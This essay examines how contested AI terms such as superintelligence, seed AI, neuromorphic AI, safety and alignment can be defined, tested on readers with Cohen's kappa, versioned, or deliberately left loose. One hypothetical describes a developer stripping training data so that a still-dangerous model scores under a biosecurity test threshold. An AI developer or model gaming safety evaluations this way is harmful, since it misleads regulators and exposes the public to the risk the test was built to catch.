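Raw counts can also mislead when one side has written more than the other. *When Words Divide* (Yitzchak, Lavie and Rabinovich, 2026) collected about 78 million words from right-leaning communities on the discussion site Reddit and about 8 million from left-leaning ones. With raw counts, a word that both sides used at the same rate would have an entropy of about 0.43 and fail. Comparing uses per million words avoids this problem.

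The same study shows one way to measure a difference in meaning. The researchers labeled each political word by community, and software then gave each word a list of 300 numbers based on the words that tend to appear beside it. "Radicals" therefore got one list for the right and another for the left. The researchers calculated the distance between the two lists, which is zero if their numbers are in the same proportions. The distance was 0.424 for "radicals", 0.367 for "lockdown" and 0.143 for "wars". Snover doesn't explain how he calculates distance, so his 0.40 may not be on the same scale.

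These distances reflect differences in the words used around a term, which aren't always differences in its meaning. The neighbors of "lockdown" included "mandates" and "draconian" on the right, and "distancing" and "hospitalizations" on the left. Both sides presumably knew what a lockdown was and disagreed about whether it was a good idea. A definition wouldn't resolve that disagreement, which is why Snover's fourth criterion matters.

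His criteria also miss some words that need an entry. "Seed AI" would probably fail the test of balance, since hardly anyone outside one community uses it, but a newspaper reader who sees it still needs to know what it means. "Frontier AI" might fail the test of distance because everybody uses it in the same vague way. The criteria are best at finding words like "safety" and "superintelligence", which people think they all use with the same meaning.

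### Writing the sentence

The standard method in ISO 704 is to name the wider class a thing belongs to and then add the features that separate it from others in that class. An optical mouse, for example, is a computer mouse (the class) that detects movement by light (the feature). Other facts belong in a note. For example, a definition of penguins can leave their home in the far south to a note, because readers don't need that fact to tell penguins from other birds.

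Definitions can fail by being circular, inaccurate or negative, and the current edition of ISO's *Terminology work* (2022) still has sections on all three. If a glossary defines seed AI as "AI capable of recursive self-improvement" and recursive self-improvement as "what a seed AI does", a reader who knows neither term learns neither. Defining a neuromorphic chip as "a chip that runs neural networks" is too broad, because ordinary graphics chips do that, while "a chip with a billion artificial neurons" is too narrow. "A chip that isn't a conventional processor" doesn't explain what the chip is, and would include a quantum chip.

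ISO also recommends a substitution test, in which the writer replaces the term with its definition in a real sentence and checks that the meaning stays the same. Bostrom's definition passes this test in "The signatories want to prohibit superintelligence." It fails in "The agency filters its email with Super Intelligence" because a spam filter doesn't meet that definition, so the word has a second sense that needs its own definition. ISO 704 uses labels to distinguish such senses. For example, "pointer" with the label "programming" is a kind of variable, and "pointer" with the label "user interface" is a symbol such as an arrow on the screen.

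### Choosing where to draw the line

These rules help people describe a concept clearly, but AI safety writers often have to decide what the concept should be. Carnap's method of explication, which replaces a loose concept with a more exact one, is about that decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* describes his four criteria:

- **Similarity**: The new concept should still do the main jobs of the old one.
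- **Exactness**: It should be clearer than the old one, though it needn't be perfectly precise.
- **Fruitfulness**: It should help people state general truths or connect with theories that already work.
- **Simplicity**: Among concepts that do equally well on the other three, the simplest is best.

The criteria can conflict. People once counted whales as fish, and biologists stopped because a category without whales was more useful for research. They gave up some similarity for fruitfulness. The President's order also reduced similarity by applying "Super Intelligence" to all AI, but the change doesn't seem to help anyone explain or predict anything new.

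A definition can also become too exact, because a writer can always add another clause to cover another odd case. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) treats simplicity as a limit on such additions.

Two people can apply these criteria and reach different definitions. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, uses nearly the same four criteria and defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies Carnap's criteria to AGI, but its aim is a definition that independent evaluators can use to settle public claims. Carnap held that no replacement is the correct one, only more or less useful for a purpose, so the writer should state the purpose before drafting.

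The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that the original problem was often a product of confused language. Strawson's worry is reasonable in AI safety, where someone who asks whether machines are about to outthink us may not be satisfied to hear that a model passed 41 tests out of 50. An entry can't remove this worry, but it can list the term's other senses so that readers notice if the subject has changed.

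### Making the test fit the concept

In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers pay too much attention to whether they applied their methods correctly and too little to what they are measuring. Their example is "hallucination", which researchers have used for nonsense, factual errors, content that isn't in the input and content that isn't in the training data. Suppose a model summarizes a report and adds a true fact that the report doesn't mention. This is a hallucination if the term means content that isn't in the input, but not if it means a factual error. Two laboratories could therefore publish different hallucination rates for the same model without either making a mistake.

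Even when a concept is clearly defined, a test meant to measure it may measure something else. Researchers say such a test lacks construct validity. Olteanu and colleagues discuss an AI system that scores high on a test of mathematical reasoning. Someone could conclude that the system accurately answers textbook questions in linear algebra, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The score supports the second, much stronger claim only if the test covers what experts do.

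A glossary should probably keep a term's definition separate from the test for it, so that people can replace the test when developers learn to game it without changing the concept. ISO 704 makes a similar distinction, treating operational definitions as explanations rather than proper definitions. OpenAI and Microsoft partly made the test the definition with their $100 billion threshold. Laws are different from glossaries, because an inspector may need a number that settles the matter.

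### The entries

The plain layer of each entry below has a one-sentence definition, an example and a non-example. The technical layer has an exact statement, a test, borderline cases and competing senses. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni argue in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *“Basically pleasant bureaucrat” vs. “Sexy murder poet”* (2026), that many AI terms combine a narrow technical definition with everyday associations. A good non-example rules out the everyday reading before it misleads readers.

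These are worked examples, and no standards body has approved them.

**Superintelligence** (December 2026)

- In plain words: A mind far better than the best people at almost every kind of thinking.
- Example: An imaginary machine that outdoes every scientist at science, every general at strategy and every novelist at writing, and is just as far ahead at nearly all other mental work.
- Not an example: A chess program, which is far better than people at only one thing, or the chatbot on your phone.
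- Technical statement: Intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of the best humans in virtually all domains of interest.
- Test: None is generally accepted. Evaluators should choose the domains and the human experts before they start, and publish a separate result for each domain.
- Borderline cases: The strongest models of late 2026 (probably not), and a thousand fast copies of a human-level system.
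- Rival senses: Any AI at all (the US executive branch), or AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks (part of the Sanders and Casar bill).

The entry adds "the best" to Bostrom's wording to remove the ambiguity of "humans". It leaves "greatly" vague because any number would be arbitrary and few arguments about superintelligence depend on one.

**Neuromorphic AI** (December 2026)

In plain words, this is AI modeled on the brain, but the word may refer to its chips, its algorithms or a partial copy of a brain. A single technical statement would have to cover a low-power chip and a machine that might rival human intelligence, so the entry has three:

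| Sense | Technical statement | Example | Not an example | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | AI running on chips whose circuits imitate features of nerve cells or their connections | A gesture recognizer on Intel's Loihi chip | A chatbot on ordinary graphics chips | AI on IBM's NorthPole, which keeps memory beside its circuits but doesn't use spikes |
| Algorithms | AI whose method copies a specific mechanism of the brain, whatever it runs on | A spiking network on a laptop | A standard neural network, which is only loosely inspired by the brain | A standard network with one learning rule taken from neuroscience |
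| Partial copy (Bostrom) | Advanced AI that copies some of the brain's organization without emulating a whole brain | An imaginary machine that learns the way the cortex does | A complete emulation of one person's brain | A simulation of a generic human brain |

An engineer can test whether either of the first two senses applies by inspecting the chip or the algorithm. The third sense has no test yet because nobody has built such a machine. If a writer doesn't indicate which sense they mean, an editor should mark the word as ambiguous instead of guessing. Snover's software does the same when it can't identify a sense with enough confidence.

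**Seed AI** (first draft)

- In plain words: An AI built to improve itself again and again until it is far more capable than when it began.
- Example: An imaginary program that rewrites its own code, becomes a better programmer as a result, and uses that skill to rewrite itself again.
- Not an example: A phone app that installs updates written by its makers.
- Technical statement: Initial AI system designed to improve itself repeatedly until it is far more capable than when it began.
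- Test: Run the first version and a later one on the same tasks and hardware, and compare their results.
- Borderline cases: A system whose programmers still do most of the work, and a model that trains a successor instead of changing itself.
- Rival senses: An AI that improves itself by rewriting its own source code without human intervention.

### A chess program breaks the draft

In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself, and within a day was beating one of the strongest chess programs in the world. Its designers built it to improve itself repeatedly, and it became far more capable. It meets every condition in the draft and would pass the test, but few people who use the term would call it a seed AI.

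The definition in the AI Impacts glossary has the same gap, since a modest chess program can "bootstrap" into an impressive one.

What AlphaZero lacks is any ability to improve AI. It got better at chess, while its learning method stayed as its designers had written it. Yampolskiy's distinction between self-improvement and recursive self-improvement depends on this difference, so the entry should include it:

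- In plain words: An AI built to improve itself again and again, getting better at the work of improving AI as it goes, until it is far more capable than when it began.
- Not an example: A chess program that learns by playing against itself. It gets better at chess but not at improving AI.
- Technical statement: Initial AI system designed to improve itself repeatedly, and to become better at improving AI as it does so, until it is far more capable than when it began.
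- Test: Give the first version and a later one the same AI to improve, with the same computing power and the same amount of time, and see whether the later version makes more progress.

The technical and plain-language statements both had to change, because changing only the technical one would have led specialists to exclude AlphaZero and laypeople to include it. The test also had to change, because the old one measured whether the system had improved, not whether it had become better at making improvements. AlphaZero is a more useful non-example than the phone app, because readers are more likely to misclassify it.

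The revised entry leaves two cases undecided. A system that gets stuck after two rounds would fail the test, although its makers designed it as a seed AI. The simplest answer is to call it a seed AI that didn't work, and to use the test only to check whether a seed AI works. The model that trains a successor could count as a seed AI if the successor takes over improving AI. That uses "itself" loosely, but a definition limited to programs that edit their own code might exclude the systems people are worried about.

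### Trying the entries on readers

The writer of a definition is a poor judge of whether it is clear. A better way to check a definition of "seed AI" is to write 50 short descriptions of systems, some easy to classify and some difficult, and ask people which ones are seed AIs. Specialists see only the technical layer of the definition, and laypeople see only the plain one. If the two layers cover the same systems, the two groups should give similar answers.

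Counting how often they agree isn't enough, because two people who mostly say "no" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a specialist says "yes" to 15 of the 50 descriptions and a layperson says "yes" to 17, including 12 of the same ones. Both say "no" to 30, so they agree on 42, or 84 percent. If they had answered at random but said "yes" equally often, they would agree 56.4 percent of the time on average (0.30 × 0.34 + 0.70 × 0.66). Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.564) ÷ (1 − 0.564), or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

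Another specialist and layperson might each say "yes" to five descriptions but have only one in common, so they agree on one of the nine systems that either of them called a seed AI. They also agree on 42 of the 50 descriptions, or 84 percent, but chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement, so their kappa is only 0.11. Anyone who looked only at the 84 percent would think both pairs understood the definition equally well.

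With larger groups, researchers can average kappa over many pairs of specialists and laypeople. This average has no natural pass mark, and it depends on how many difficult cases the set includes. People can also agree because they share a misunderstanding, so researchers should check their answers to the clear cases against the entry. Comparing these groups with a third that sees no definition would show whether the entry helped.

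The individual answers are often more useful than the overall score. If laypeople keep saying "yes" to a system that specialists reject, the plain sentence is too broad. If both groups are split over a system that the entry doesn't mention, that system should probably be added to the borderline cases. Some readers should also see the plain sentence inside a news article, because definitions that people had to hover over didn't make the text feel easier to read in the jargon experiment.

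### Dates and revisions

Every entry needs a date because usage changes. "Superintelligence", for example, acquired a new official meaning in a single day. Yitzchak and colleagues tracked 850 political words from 2008 to 2023 and found a significant trend towards greater difference between the two Reddit communities for 119 of them, and the opposite trend for only 5. Those communities may be more partisan than most people, and nobody has shown that AI terms follow the same pattern.

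Readers should also be able to see who can change an entry and what they changed. Snover records his standardized senses in a log that he can add to but not erase. He marks most of the senses as his own inventions, which is more honest than presenting them as discoveries.

Some edits to an entry don't change the concept it defines. If Congress adopts a new legal definition of "Super Intelligence", the editor can add it to the rival senses and leave the main statement alone. A clearer example doesn't change the concept either. But the new wording for seed AI excludes AlphaZero, which the first draft included, so by ISO's rule it defines a different concept and needs a new version number. The old version should stay available because someone may have used it in a forecast or contract, and readers will need it to work out what that person meant.

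## When is a loose term more useful than a precise one?

Even a clear, dated entry with good examples can do harm if people were better off with the loose term. Philosophers, sociologists and historians of science have given reasons this can happen, though most weren't thinking about AI.

### Words that people compete over

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) argues that anyone who uses certain words, such as "art", "democracy" or "social justice", joins an argument about what they mean. Gallie imagines a bowling championship with no points, judges or final, in which the champions are whoever plays best. One team relies on speed and another on direction, and each team's supporters insist that theirs are the true champions. The argument isn't pointless, because a brilliant display of fast bowling may win over a wavering supporter of the other team. But no rule could settle it,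 because the two sides disagree about what it means to play well.

A concept works like this only if using it credits someone with an achievement that has several parts, which people can rank differently. For example, people may think democracy is mainly about the power to remove a government, an equal chance to hold office, or citizens' constant participation in politics, so someone who defines it by elections alone is taking a side in that disagreement.

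Defining "safe" or "aligned" precisely can mean taking a side in a moral dispute. People usually mean "aligned" as praise, but they rank the user's wishes, the developer's aims and society's values differently. Defining alignment as obedience to the user would favor one of those rankings. "Seed AI" and "neuromorphic" don't have this problem, because defining them doesn't settle a moral question.

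Gallie also distinguished contested concepts from muddled ones. People who dispute a contested concept must all look back to the same example they admire, as the teams copy the same great players, and their competition must plausibly help them live up to it. "Alignment" is partly muddled, so using two terms would clear up part of the disagreement between the bank's engineers and the customer who wanted a cheap mortgage, but they could still argue about whose interests should come first.

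A glossary can list competing definitions of a term without choosing one, but a law often can't. If a legislature requires AI to be "safe" without defining the word, companies decide what it means until somebody sues, and then judges decide.

### A museum that worked without agreement

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the early years of a zoology museum at the University of California, Berkeley. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for theories about evolution and habitat. Its founder, Annie Alexander, and many amateur collectors wanted a record of California's vanishing wildlife. The university wanted prestige, and the trappers wanted money. They cooperated for decades without agreeing on what the specimens were for.

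Star and Griesemer attribute this partly to "boundary objects", which each group can use in its own way while everyone still recognizes them as the same thing. California was one. The collectors' maps showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline of the state.

Wang (2024) argues in *Contesting AI Safety* that "AI safety" is also a boundary object. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used "safety" for issues from civil rights to biosecurity, so people with very different worries could support it. But the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety problem, while SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, focused on mass casualties and huge financial losses, so a model could pass one standard and fail the other.

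Forcing people to agree on a meaning can also break up an alliance. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite "we are the 99%", a slogan vague enough to unite people angry about debt, housing and wages. The Statement on Superintelligence probably gained signatures in the same way. Vagueness is fine for a petition, but its supporters will discover how much they disagree when someone has to draft the ban it calls for.

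The museum also had strict rules. Collectors had to record in a standard notebook where and when they caught each animal, because without a label, as one zoologist put it, a specimen is "just dead meat". The rules covered only how to collect, so people could still disagree about why they were collecting. Star (2010), in *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière ! Réflexions sur l’origine d’un concept*, later objected that people who borrowed the idea of boundary objects had concentrated on flexible meanings and neglected how the work was organized.

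AI safety has a flexible term but fewer shared records to go with it, and there isn't much sign that the term brings safety and ethics researchers together. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, using keywords to label them as safety (including scheming and existential risk) or ethics (including bias and accountability). It found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5 percent of papers supplied more than 85 percent of the connections between the two.

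The divide may be smaller than those figures suggest, because about half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both lists. We also can't tell from the figures whether researchers would cooperate less without a shared word. But Roytburg and Miller also point out that ethics researchers who study "transparency" and safety researchers who study "interpretability" are both trying to understand opaque models. A shared definition might help them find each other.

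### Measuring temperature before understanding it

Scientists often can't define something exactly until they understand it, and they may need rough measurements to understand it. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker kept his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another", as quoted in *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang.

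Agreeing on two fixed points, the freezing and boiling of water, didn't solve the problem. The NYU notes compare three thermometers filled with different liquids. All three agree at 0 and 100 degrees, but not in between:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

A committee could have defined temperature as the reading on a mercury thermometer. That definition would have been precise, but it would have given nobody a reason to think the thermometer was accurate. The fixed points used to calibrate thermometers needed work too, since water can be heated past its usual boiling point without boiling.

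In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether those of the same type agreed with one another. Air thermometers agreed more closely than mercury ones made from different kinds of glass. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. Chang calls this kind of progress "epistemic iteration", which The HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it.

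Today's tests of AGI are much like those thermometers. They agree about a chess program and an imaginary machine that can do everything, but disagree about the models in between. Declaring one of them the true definition now would be a mistake.

But the history of temperature is a weak argument for keeping terms vague. Regnault could make progress because each thermometer gave a definite reading that he could compare with others, which he couldn't have done with descriptions such as "rather warm". The history supports using exact tests that researchers expect to replace, while leaving the concept open. The comparison may also be too optimistic, because temperature turned out to be a single quantity and general intelligence may not be.

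### Giving people a line to stay under

Once a rule depends on a number, people have a reason to change the number without changing what it was supposed to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

Suppose a law requires extra security for any model that correctly answers at least 120 of 200 questions about dangerous biology. A company's model gets 128. The company removes the material behind ten of those answers from the training data, and the next version gets 118. The law no longer applies, although the model could help a criminal almost as much as before. Keeping the questions secret would make this harder, but then honest developers couldn't easily check whether the law applied to their models.

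A numerical limit can also stop serving its purpose even when nobody cheats, as happened to the export limits on computers in the 1990s and could happen to compute thresholds.

A vaguer rule might make people think harder about the danger itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin's argument that some "fog" in the law keeps people alert. She cites roads where planners removed markings and signals. Evidence suggests that drivers there slowed down and had fewer accidents because they had to watch one another.

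A vague rule works for drivers partly because a driver can see the pedestrian. An AI developer may get no such warning, and its competitors gain from interpreting the rule in their own favor. People can game a vague rule by hiring lawyers, just as they can game a precise one by adjusting the training data. The EU's combination of a numerical threshold and a regulator's judgment is probably safer than a vague rule.

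### When a chatbot picks the meaning

Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry mainly about unrequested precision. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model processes a word with several reasonable meanings and interprets it as having just one, bypassing the arguments people would normally have over what it means.

In 2023, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen the catalog. The Bible is an obvious borderline case. A librarian might have argued about it with parents or colleagues, but a yes or no from a chatbot doesn't show that the answer was debatable. In an insurance case, an American judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". The answer was yes, but it changed to no with other prompts.

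According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, when a model picks one meaning of a loose term, users may get less practice at weighing meanings and may never hear about the alternatives. They may also mistake a value judgment for a fact, as when a manager asks which applicant is "most qualified" and receives a name. If many people rely on a few models, one meaning can become standard without anybody having chosen it.

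This affects AI safety because companies train models with written principles that contain words such as "harmful". The paper discusses an experiment by He and colleagues in which separately trained models applied Anthropic's principles to the same scenarios. The models disagreed about what counted as humanity's benefit in 85 percent of the scenarios. He and colleagues wanted to reduce the disagreement, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it reflects a real moral choice, and that agreement might be worse because it would hide that choice.

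Their paper is a conceptual argument with examples, and it doesn't measure how often these harms occur. They also concede that models often have to pick one meaning to be useful. The main problem is that the choice is hidden, and publishing a definition alongside its rival senses makes the choice visible. One remedy they describe is to have a model apply several paraphrases of the same policy and return the case to a person if the verdicts differ. A company could try this with its own definition of "harmful" before training anything on it.

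### Who profits from a vague word?

In Marketplace's *The hidden meanings of the AI industry's favorite words* (2024), the journalist Karen Hao is more suspicious than we have been about why people leave words loose. She says that when the public hears "safety", they think of privacy, bias and other harms to themselves, while many AI researchers mean preventing a system from going rogue. A company can therefore announce that it invests heavily in safety, and the public will assume that it is working on problems it may be ignoring.

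Hao finds the same trick in other terms. Companies take "transparency" to mean publishing their code, which lets them call it impossible, although the code wouldn't show most people how a model makes decisions. "Hallucination" makes an error sound like a passing malfunction, but she thinks such errors come from how the technology works. She worries most that lawmakers will copy the companies' definitions into the rules meant to restrain those companies.

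Hao's main example is a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and she is a little unfair to it. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase, not a machine going rogue. *Alignment and safety part one what is AI safety*, by a long-time member of the community worried about extinction, gives a different history: people adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable by broadening it to include things like car crashes. Hao thinks the term hides ordinary harms behind exotic ones and the insider thinks it did roughly the reverse, but in both accounts someone benefited from the double meaning.

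O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that talk of superintelligence is an "apparatus of power" that turns questions about layoffs, surveillance and corporate accountability into abstract puzzles about controlling a future machine. In his view, this lets the people building the technology present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians. He contrasts this hypothetical danger with an algorithm that already controls the movements of Amazon warehouse workers.

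A precise definition wouldn't answer O'Sullivan, because his complaint is about which problems get attention. He does have evidence that attention affects policy, since Biden's order mentioned labor and discrimination but put its strongest duties on developers of the largest models. But those are the companies that O'Sullivan says profit from the talk, which fits badly with his claim that their role calls for "minimal regulation". Hao's reply is that big companies may welcome rules that entrench their position. That may be true of some rules, but it can't explain the support for a bill that would send their staff to prison. A warning can also be correct even if it benefits the person giving it.

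A more innocent explanation for the looseness is that AI can harm people in new ways. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that with AI, "safety" has spread beyond the narrower sense used by systems engineers to new kinds of harm, such as injustice and extinction, and to milder ones, such as lower emotional wellbeing. They think the technology caused much of this, because a chatbot can harm people in ways that a power station can't.

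Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* argues that the people who guard against bioweapons shouldn't also be responsible for the diversity of AI-generated images. But it also reports that Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, thinks "AI safety" has always covered a hodgepodge of issues.

Fearnley and Habli think the spread of "safety" is both a symptom of an unsettled field and a tool in fights over money and influence. A practical way to tell which explanation applies is to ask the speaker what they mean. A researcher with an unsettled concept can usually say which harms a particular study covers. If a company won't say which harms its safety budget covers, or gives investors one answer and regulators another, the subject's difficulty is a poor excuse. Critics suspect the same pattern with "AGI".

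### Which uses can stay loose?

A loose term is usually good enough when people who apply it differently to the same system can sort out the difference in conversation. A conference on "AI safety" can accept one paper on lonely chatbot users and another on AI takeover, and at worst some attendees won't be interested in every talk. Loose terms also suit the names of fields, research programs in their first years, and the titles of petitions. An exact definition could even do harm in these cases by excluding people whose work turns out to matter.

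The same conference needs a stricter definition of safety if it offers a prize for the safest model. Otherwise, two laboratories that test for different harms could both claim to have won, and nobody could say which was right. The organizers have to publish the test, though they don't have to settle what safety really is.

A forecast needs a way to decide who was right. "AGI by 2030" doesn't have one, so the forecaster can claim success or move the date whatever happens. A forecast, like a contract, can still use a somewhat vague term if the people making it name a judge in advance, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its panel.

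Criminal law needs the most precise terms. A judge can later settle what a forecast or a contract meant, but a developer has to know whether training a model would be a crime before she does it. If nobody can tell her, she may abandon harmless work, or go ahead in good faith and face 20 years in prison.
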